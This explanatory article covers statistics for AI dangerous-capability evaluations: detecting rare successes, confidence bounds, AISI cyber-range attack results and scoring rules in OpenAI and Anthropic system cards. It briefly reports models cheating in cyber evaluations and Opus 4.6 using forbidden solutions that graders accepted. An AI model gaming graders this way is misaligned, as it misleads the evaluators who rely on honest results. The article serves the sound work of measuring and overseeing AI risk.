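# Statistical power for detecting hazardous AI capabilities that rarely succeed

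## Attempts, success rates and the chance of seeing a rare success

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as taking over a computer network or guiding a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes run them too. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by the UK government, recommends practices for managing risk that include capability evaluations, threat modelling and incident reporting.

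Such a test measures ability, which *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. Misalignment is a separate issue, concerning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that never misbehaves on its own can still be dangerous if someone asks it to help cause harm.

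In every evaluation, testers choose some tasks and give the system a limited number of attempts at each. A task is one problem with a defined goal, and an attempt is one run at it from a fresh start, ending in success or failure. Suppose a model can take over a simulated network in one of fifty attempts on average, and the testers run only ten. The most likely result is ten failures, from which a reader could easily conclude that the model cannot do it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. Power is often very low when successes are rare and attempts are few.

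### Why one attempt succeeds and the next one fails

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature; at temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the output still varies in practice at temperature zero, although in theory it should be the same every time. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

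Randomness between runs may change only a word or two of a short answer. An agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and read the results, works through a long chain of steps that each depend on the earlier ones, so a small difference can change the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same programming task, adding a method to a class in the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a remark about searching for the class and the other with a remark about checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

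Early splits like this were typical. For one of the three models in the study, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token under the usual temperature and at the 56th under temperature zero. The study covered 60,000 attempts, with ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks in each of twelve configurations. A configuration's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was used.

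Scores vary much more from run to run on a single task than on an average over 500 tasks, where good luck on one task largely cancels bad luck on another. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, and a third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), the coding model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test points five times in an identical set-up. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

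The problem persists in stronger models. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 25 banking tasks published in October, gave each model eight attempts per task. In one setting, a Gemini model fully completed 19 tasks in some attempts but not others, and never fully completed the other six. None of these three benchmarks tests anything dangerous, but dangerous-capability tests give the same kinds of agent long tasks, so there is little reason to expect more consistent behaviour there.

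Saying that a model "can" or "cannot" do a task leaves out how often it succeeds. The per-attempt success rate, p, measures this. It is the true probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds under stated test conditions, or the share of successes in an endless series of fresh attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is fixed for a given task and agent, though generally unknown. Repeated attempts can have different outcomes even though p stays the same. Testers see only a sample of attempts. If three out of ten succeed, they estimate p at 30%, but the true value may well be 15% or 50%.

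### The chance of at least one success

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Any other outcome contains at least one success, so

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a capability works one time in a hundred, the chance of seeing at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Many people would guess a figure closer to 100%, because the expected number of successes is one. That average includes series with two or three successes, so other series must have none.

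For the probability that all n attempts fail to be at most 5%, a test must satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, where p is the success rate per attempt. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

| True success rate p | Chance of a success within 10 attempts | Attempts for an 80% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 32 | 59 |
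| 2% | 18% | 80 | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Each tenfold drop in p requires roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of seeing a success. This is manageable when an attempt is one prompt and one short reply, but harder when an attempt occupies an agent for hours or when the test subject is a person working at a laboratory bench.

The last three columns show power, which here is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds at a given success rate. Ten attempts have 40% power against p = 5%, so six out of ten such tests would miss a capability that works one time in twenty. Power always depends on the size of the effect being tested for, which here is the success rate. When researchers compare two systems, the effect is the difference between their average scores. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical spread they had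 measured, about nine full runs of their benchmark per system would detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs would detect a one-point improvement. With 500 tasks in a run, nine runs come to 4,500 attempts per system. Those attempts are needed to distinguish two similar averages, whereas a test for a rare success needs enough attempts to observe one success.

Published results often come in two related measures. Pass@1 is the average success rate when each task gets one attempt. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a single task, pass@k is simply the formula above with k in place of n, and pass@1 is p. (Estimating pass@k from a limited record takes a slightly different formula.)

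When there are several tasks, the average pass@1 is not enough to calculate pass@k, because success rates can differ between tasks. In one configuration reported by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every task had had that success rate, five attempts would have solved 88% of them, but the measured pass@5 was 52.9%. The average combined tasks that the agent solved nearly every time with tasks that it almost never solved, and retries add little on either kind. The gain from 34% to 53% is still large, and a report that gave only pass@1 would not show it. A low pass@1 also doesn't show whether a model is weak on every task or reliable on a few and very poor on the rest, which is an important difference when the capability is hazardous.

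### What a row of failures leaves open

Testers rarely know p beforehand. They have only a record of attempts, and the case of most interest here is the zero-success result, in which every attempt failed. This result does not prove that p is zero, because any p below 100% can produce it, and a small p will produce it most of the time.

What the record can do is make large values of p implausible. If p were 50%, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand tests. If p were 5%, they would happen in 60% of tests and should surprise nobody. The usual convention is to draw the line at the value of p for which the observed record would have had a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 again, and this time solving for p, gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

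upper bound on p after n failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The classical source is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" gives a shortcut, the rule of three, for medical complications that have not yet occurred in a series of patients. After n patients without the complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the shortcut works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

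Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on a single such series. They also warned against treating a small series' high upper bound as a sign that its true complication rate is higher, since the bound is high because the series contains little information.

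Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 observations, but many AI tests have fewer. Browne's correction, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, is to divide three by n + 1.7, which is nearly as easy to remember.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound on p | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 44.8% |
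| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The first two rows matter most in practice. Five failures are compatible with a capability that works almost half the time, and ten with one that works a quarter of the time. In *Bank-World*, the Gemini model never fully completed six of the banking tasks in eight attempts at each, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 31% on any one of them. Some reports give a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side. This makes the upper bound higher (31% after ten failures), so bounds from two reports are comparable only if both use the same convention.

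Routine software can also give a misleading standard error when no attempt succeeds. The textbook standard error of a success rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate used for p. When the observed rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, and a chart will show a bar of no height with no error bar, as if the testers had measured the rate perfectly. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this establishes nothing about the true probability.

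### Power and the upper bound are different statements

Power and the upper bound are easy to confuse because the same equation yields both. Fifty-nine attempts have 95% power against p = 5%, and 59 straight failures put the upper bound just under 5%. Power depends on the design of the test, so testers can compute it before the first attempt for any p they assume, and the results don't change it. The upper bound is calculated from the results, so a single success in the 59 attempts would raise it but leave the power unchanged.

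Neither number is the probability that the model has the capability. "95% confidence" describes the procedure: whatever the true p, a tester who always computes the bound this way will place it below p in at most 5% of tests. Calculating the probability that p lies below some value requires a prior, which is a view of p from before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for stating the prior openly and basing it on everything already known, because different "neutral" priors can give conflicting advice, and an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire when someone uses it as an estimate in a later decision. With few attempts, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After ten failures, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average p of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 4.5%.

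### What the formulas take for granted

The calculations assume that attempts are independent, so that no shared cause makes them fail together, and that p is the same for every attempt. They also assume that the judge, human or automatic, counts every success and no failures.

Even when all of this holds, a bound computed from attempts pooled across tasks applies only to the average success rate over those tasks. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten tasks, putting n = 100 into the formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on that average. For any one task, there are only ten failures to go on, and the bound is 26%. A model with p = 20% on one task and zero on the other nine would average only 2%, and it would fail all hundred attempts in about 11% of such tests. If that one task is the dangerous one, the 3% figure is badly misleading.

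More attempts at the same tasks also reveal little about tasks outside the test. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and asks evaluators to say which one they are estimating. Milletarì and Kundu show how large the error can be, using simulated data for 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for performance on the wider population, while accounting for which attempts shared a task gave 0.073, almost three times as much. More attempts per task would shrink the first figure towards zero but not the second, because the test would still contain only 20 tasks.

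The remaining limit is that the result holds only "under stated test conditions". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which builds on the 1983 result, argues that a measured rate depends not only on the model but also on the scoring rule, the threat model, the sampling protocol and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, token budget and other help that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. Changing any of these may change p even if the model stays the same. Ten failures with one set of tools put p below 26% only for that set, so someone with better tools could have a higher success rate.

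## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. Some of its tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One attempt can take many hours, and most models have had ten or fewer full-length attempts.

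The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In both ranges the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it can break in.

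Each full-length attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens and ended there even if the model was still making progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, lists ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones for each of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Four other models each had only five, plus ten or fifteen attempts that stopped at 10 million tokens. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, each had ten short attempts and no full-length ones.

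Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

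| Model | Range | Full-length attempts completed | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Opus 4.6; GPT-5.4 (each) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
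| Opus 4.5; Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5.1 Codex; GPT-5.3-Codex (each) | The Last Ones | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

### How much three successes in ten reveal

The intervals in the table follow from the binomial distribution. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

probability of exactly x successes in n attempts = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of n. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 6.7%. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 65.2%. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. It errs on the wide side, and some prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 11% to 60% here.

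Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a model that succeeds once in nine attempts and with one that succeeds more than half the time. The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable for counts this small. It gives a range of 2% to 58% for three successes in ten, and for one in ten its lower end falls below zero.

A single success noticeably changes these figures. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5's first result as two of ten, which puts the lower end of the interval at 2.5%, compared with 6.7% for three of ten. AISI's May post gives three of ten and does not comment on the change. Scoring errors could have a similar effect. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one of the three completions here were a false success, a third of the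 evidence would be invalid.

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has only a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 65% in ten. Five attempts, the number recorded for Opus 4.5 and the three others, would therefore miss such a capability more often than not.

More attempts would help, and the tokens for them are fairly cheap. AISI estimated in July that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. Estimating a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 attempts, which would cost just under $7,000. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.19. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true rate is 1%, and with that model they would cost about $360. These figures exclude staff time and the computers that simulate the network, but ten attempts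 is still a low number for tests that inform governments.

### Comparing two models

The earlier Mythos version succeeded in three of its ten attempts and the later one in six, but this difference is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would be scattered at random over the twenty attempts, and the split would be at least as uneven as three against six in 37% of cases. The later version would have needed nine successes in ten for the difference to be significant.

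The later version may still be better, because the test had little chance of showing an improvement. If the true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per version would reach significance only about 12% of the time, and 80% power would require about 50 attempts per version. The later version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had not. Better results on both ranges make a real improvement more believable than the counts on either range alone.

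Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of ten. The same test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this difference. If Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 10%, it would still fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so which model succeeds first depends partly on luck and on how many attempts each one gets.

### What the step counts add

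If only full completions count, a model that stops at the second step and one that stops at the thirty-first both score zero. AISI therefore also counts steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Step counts can distinguish between models that never finish, and they can show progress long before the first completion.

Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the three completed attempts. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in all, and the three completed attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6 averaged overall. Three scores of 32 and seven around 18 also imply a standard deviation of at least seven steps. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied that much, the six-step gap would narrowly miss significance too. The gap might be significant if those attempts were tightly bunched,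 but the published averages don't show how much they varied.

In AISI's charts, the shaded band around each average shows the range from the worst attempt to the best, not a confidence interval. As attempts accumulate, a confidence interval narrows, but this range can only stay the same or widen. For some models, the average is based on fifteen attempts up to 10 million tokens and five after that, so a bend in the line at that point may come from the smaller sample.

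The average number of steps a model completes does not determine its success rate. A model that stopped at step 22 every time because it lacked one skill would have a p of zero, but Mythos Preview had the same average and completed the range three times. The steps also differ in difficulty, so the last ten may take far more skill than the first ten.

The reason for a stall can also be unclear. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, another model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that one cannot tell from such a record whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot keep a long plan going. On the Cooling Tower range, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, and AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, which it had not reached. One way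 to test a model on later steps is to start it from a prepared state beyond the obstacle.

### Longer attempts have higher success rates

AISI measured all of these success rates with a budget of 100 million tokens. It also plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that older models such as GPT-4o level off early on this plot, while the newest climb steeply past one million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that.

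An attempt that the budget cuts off counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded with a larger budget. A larger budget can therefore raise the probability of success but not lower it, provided the model works the same way under both budgets. Opus 4.5 failed all fifteen short attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a one-sided upper confidence bound of 18% on its success rate at 10 million tokens. Those attempts give no upper bound on its success rate at 100 million tokens, for which the five long attempts, also all failures, give a one-sided bound of 45%.

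AISI saw the same effect in its narrower cyber tasks, which it usually caps at 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that six of those tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare results across models and years, but acknowledges that capped results understate what the models can do.

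Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose a measure that keeps the number of attempts apart from their length. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction, a round being one action, such as a search, and the response to it. For a single task it is the earlier formula with a success rate that depends on T:

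PASS@(k,T) = 1 − (1 − p(T))^k.

T counts rounds here and AISI's budget counts tokens, but the reasoning carries over. To estimate the measure from n attempts of which c succeeded, Zhai and colleagues use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts from the record that contain at least one success. For Mythos Preview's three in ten, this gives 53% for two attempts and 92% for five. Simply putting p = 30% into the first formula gives 83% for five attempts, which is too low on average when the observed rate stands in for the true one. Neither figure deserves much trust, since the interval of 7% to 65% for p translates into anything from 29% to more than 99% for five attempts. And when the record has no successes, the estimate is zero for every k, however few attempts there were.

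Running more attempts cannot always make up for keeping each one short. Zhai and colleagues give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent limited to one search can find the director's name but has no search left for the nationality, and a thousand fresh attempts with one search each will fail the same way unless the agent guesses. A network attack has many such dependencies. For example, a password found on one machine may give access to the next. A tester with a billion tokens could run ten attempts of 100 million tokens or a hundred of 10 million. If the attack cannot be finished in 10 million tokens, all hundred will fail, and the formula will give an upper bound of 3% that holds only for attempts of that length.

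Zhai and colleagues suggest testing whether doubling k or adding a round to T helps more, then increasing that one. In their experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 64 attempts at each question under each of several limits. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, results stopped improving after two rounds. They count a question as outside a model's capability if all 64 attempts at five rounds fail. This is stricter than AISI's ten attempts but still allows a success rate of up to 4.6%.

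### A harder range, solved in every completed run

By December, some models were succeeding in every attempt they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The model had to take control of a fictional company's research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

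With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate has a lower limit of 74%. For GPT-6 Astra the limit is 72%, or 62% if the interrupted attempt counts as a failure, though it is reasonable to exclude that attempt if the fault was unrelated to the model. The contrast with Sol doesn't require a large sample, because even two failed attempts by one model against twelve successes by the other would give a p-value of 0.01. A dozen attempts are therefore enough when one model nearly always succeeds and the other rarely or never does, but too few for intermediate success rates like those in the Mythos results.

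Attempt length mattered here too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every attempt just short of 73 million tokens, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would have become failures. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have failed and at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would have succeeded, so a difference mainly in speed would have looked like a difference in whether the models could do the task. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI allows that Sol's failed attempts might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

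None of the intervals accounts for the differences between a range and a real network. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off security alerts, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block the next one. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines but had no security team. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outer machines as AISI had intended. These weaknesses made the ranges easier to attack than a guarded company's network would be. But better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could raise the success rate, and AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's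 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. The twelve successes can't be used to estimate that share, because all twelve attempts had the same target.

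## Scoring rules and task counts in laboratory safety reports

AISI publishes how many attempts at each cyber range succeeded. AI companies test their own models on larger sets of tasks and usually report only a single verdict or an average for each task. These results appear in a system card, a report released with a new model that covers its abilities, risks and safeguards. Companies count successes differently, so the same attempts can suggest a strong capability in one system card and a weak one in another.

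### Three ways of counting in one OpenAI report

In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports results from three cyber tests and scores each differently. The capture-the-flag test consists of professional-level hacking puzzles in which the model must break into a program or server and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle and reached a pass@12 of 88%. CVE-Bench is a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, and its pass@1 was 86.27%, or 88 successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI's own cyber range has 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model made 16 attempts at each scenario and passed 11 of the 15, where a pass required only one success.

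OpenAI uses pass@1 for CVE-Bench to measure consistency, because an attacker whose tool needs many attempts pays more and is easier to detect. But an attacker needs to discover a new way into a system only once, so a score that allows retries is better for measuring that ability.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity, a level in its safety policy for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. GPT-5.4 met OpenAI's threshold on every test. This did not prove that the model had reached High, but OpenAI could not rule it out. Three months earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.2 Thinking below High. That model's pass@12 on capture-the-flag challenges was below the threshold, and it passed six of nine range scenarios.

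On the range, a model with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 56% if the success rate is 5%, and to 15% if it is 1%. After 16 failures, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 17%, so GPT-5.4 might still succeed up to about one time in six at any of the four scenarios it failed.

At low success rates, whether a model passes or fails depends heavily on luck. GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, passed 12 scenarios, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.4's result as a step down. The difference in the totals comes from one scenario, in which the attacker must get past a firewall. If both models had a true success rate of 5% on that scenario, one would pass and the other fail in 49% of comparisons. Luck may also explain why the even older GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario, which both of its successors failed.

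The pass rate also depends on which scenarios are included. In December, GPT-5.2 passed 67% of the nine scenarios. By March the range had grown to 15 scenarios, and OpenAI listed the same model at 47%, although its results on the original nine had not changed. Four of the new scenarios have no result for GPT-5.2 and are counted as failures in the 47% figure. Its pass rate is 64% over the eleven scenarios with a result.

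### Averages and best attempts in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a test of autonomy, meaning the ability to do long pieces of work without human help. It uses 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the same set of 500 programming tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. All 45 would take a software engineer more than an hour. The threshold was to solve more than half of them, or 22.5, on average over ten runs. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 and stayed below it, as Opus 4.5 had done with 21, according to Anthropic's earlier card. (An average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, so the 21.24 must come from some other number of runs, or from incomplete ones.)

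With ten attempts per problem, random variation between attempts alone gives the average a standard error of at most 1.1 problems. The standard error would be about 0.7 problems if results varied between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues typically found. Opus 4.6 missed the threshold by 1.26 problems, which is between one and two standard errors, so the result is weak evidence that its true average is below the threshold.

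For most of its other tests of AI research ability, Anthropic reports the best of 30 attempts. A best score can stay the same while typical performance improves. For example, one task was to build software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based learning problem, and the threshold was 0.9. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a best score of 0.975, but only Opus 4.6 had an average above the threshold.

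A best score can also fall when a model improves. In another task, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program for heavy computation. Opus 4.5's best attempt made the kernel 252 times faster. Opus 4.6's best attempt with Anthropic's standard software made it only 190 times faster, although Anthropic judged the newer model substantially better at the task. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about eight hours of expert work, so a reader who saw only the best attempts with the standard software would think the newer model had lost the ability to reach that level.

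Scoring a model by its best result over many attempts can detect rare successes. On one version of a forecasting task, Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold in only one attempt. If the true success rate were one in thirty, there would be a 71% chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts, and a single success would barely change the average score.

Anthropic found grading failures and other faults that could have affected some scores, but argues that they matter little, partly because it ran each test 30 times and mostly reported the maximum. Taking the maximum protects against faults that turn a success into a failure, but makes it more likely that a failure wrongly graded as a success will set the score. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an impossible task will be scored as solved in 15% of tests with 16 attempts and 26% of tests with 30. Such errors do occur. Opus 4.6 consistently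 used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, and Anthropic had already stopped reporting two variants of the kernel task because its grader let similar solutions through.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the threshold it calls AI R&D-4. The model had passed most of the thresholds on the automated tests, so those tests could no longer support this conclusion, and Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. It asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

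Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. All five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the published count became zero of 16. Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the eleven who had said no, and checking only the yes answers for mistakes can lower the count but not raise it.

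The number of attempts also varies among Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.6 made 30 attempts at each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on the JavaScript engine V8, Anthropic ran only three trials for each of two prompting set-ups. If a model fails a task in all three trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 63%.

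| Model and test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, capture-the-flag | Not stated | 16 | pass@12 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, CVE-Bench | 34 | 3 | pass@1 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, cyber range | 15 | 16 | Any success | 11 passed |
| GPT-5.2, cyber range | 9 | 16 | Any success | 6 passed |
| Opus 4.6, hard SWE-bench problems | 45 | 10 | Average above 50% | 21.24 solved |
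| Opus 4.5, hard SWE-bench problems | 45 | 10 | Average above 50% | 21 solved |

### How much each rule registers

As a simple example, the table gives the probability that one task, attempted ten times, counts as solved under each of three possible scoring rules.

| True success rate p | Any success | At least half succeed | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
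| 10% | 65% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.99% | 35% |

A scoring rule that counts any success will usually detect a capability that works one time in ten, while a rule that requires at least half the attempts to succeed will almost never detect it. This difference grows with the number of attempts. With a hundred attempts, the first rule would detect the capability almost every time and the second practically never.

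The same contrast applies to Anthropic's 45 programming problems. A model with a 10% success rate on every problem would solve 4.5 of them on average, far below the threshold of 22.5. If any success in ten attempts counted, the same model would be credited with about 29 on average and would cross the threshold. Under that rule, a success rate of 6.7% on every problem would be enough to average 22.5. Anthropic's use of an average is reasonable here because its threshold concerns whether a model can reliably do most tasks of this length. A company that averaged scores to check whether a model could ever produce a working cyberattack would miss most of what it was looking for.

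Reports also need a rule for scoring refusals, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on a test of hands-on biology knowledge, but OpenAI also reports a score of 83.8% when refusals and evasive answers count as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model outscores the experts depends on how refusals are scored.

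### What pass@1 leaves out

Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different chances of success after retries. Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time on every task. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. Another model always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@12 are both 10%, because retries never change the result. Someone who can retry would be far more likely to succeed with the first model, at least on a task chosen in advance.

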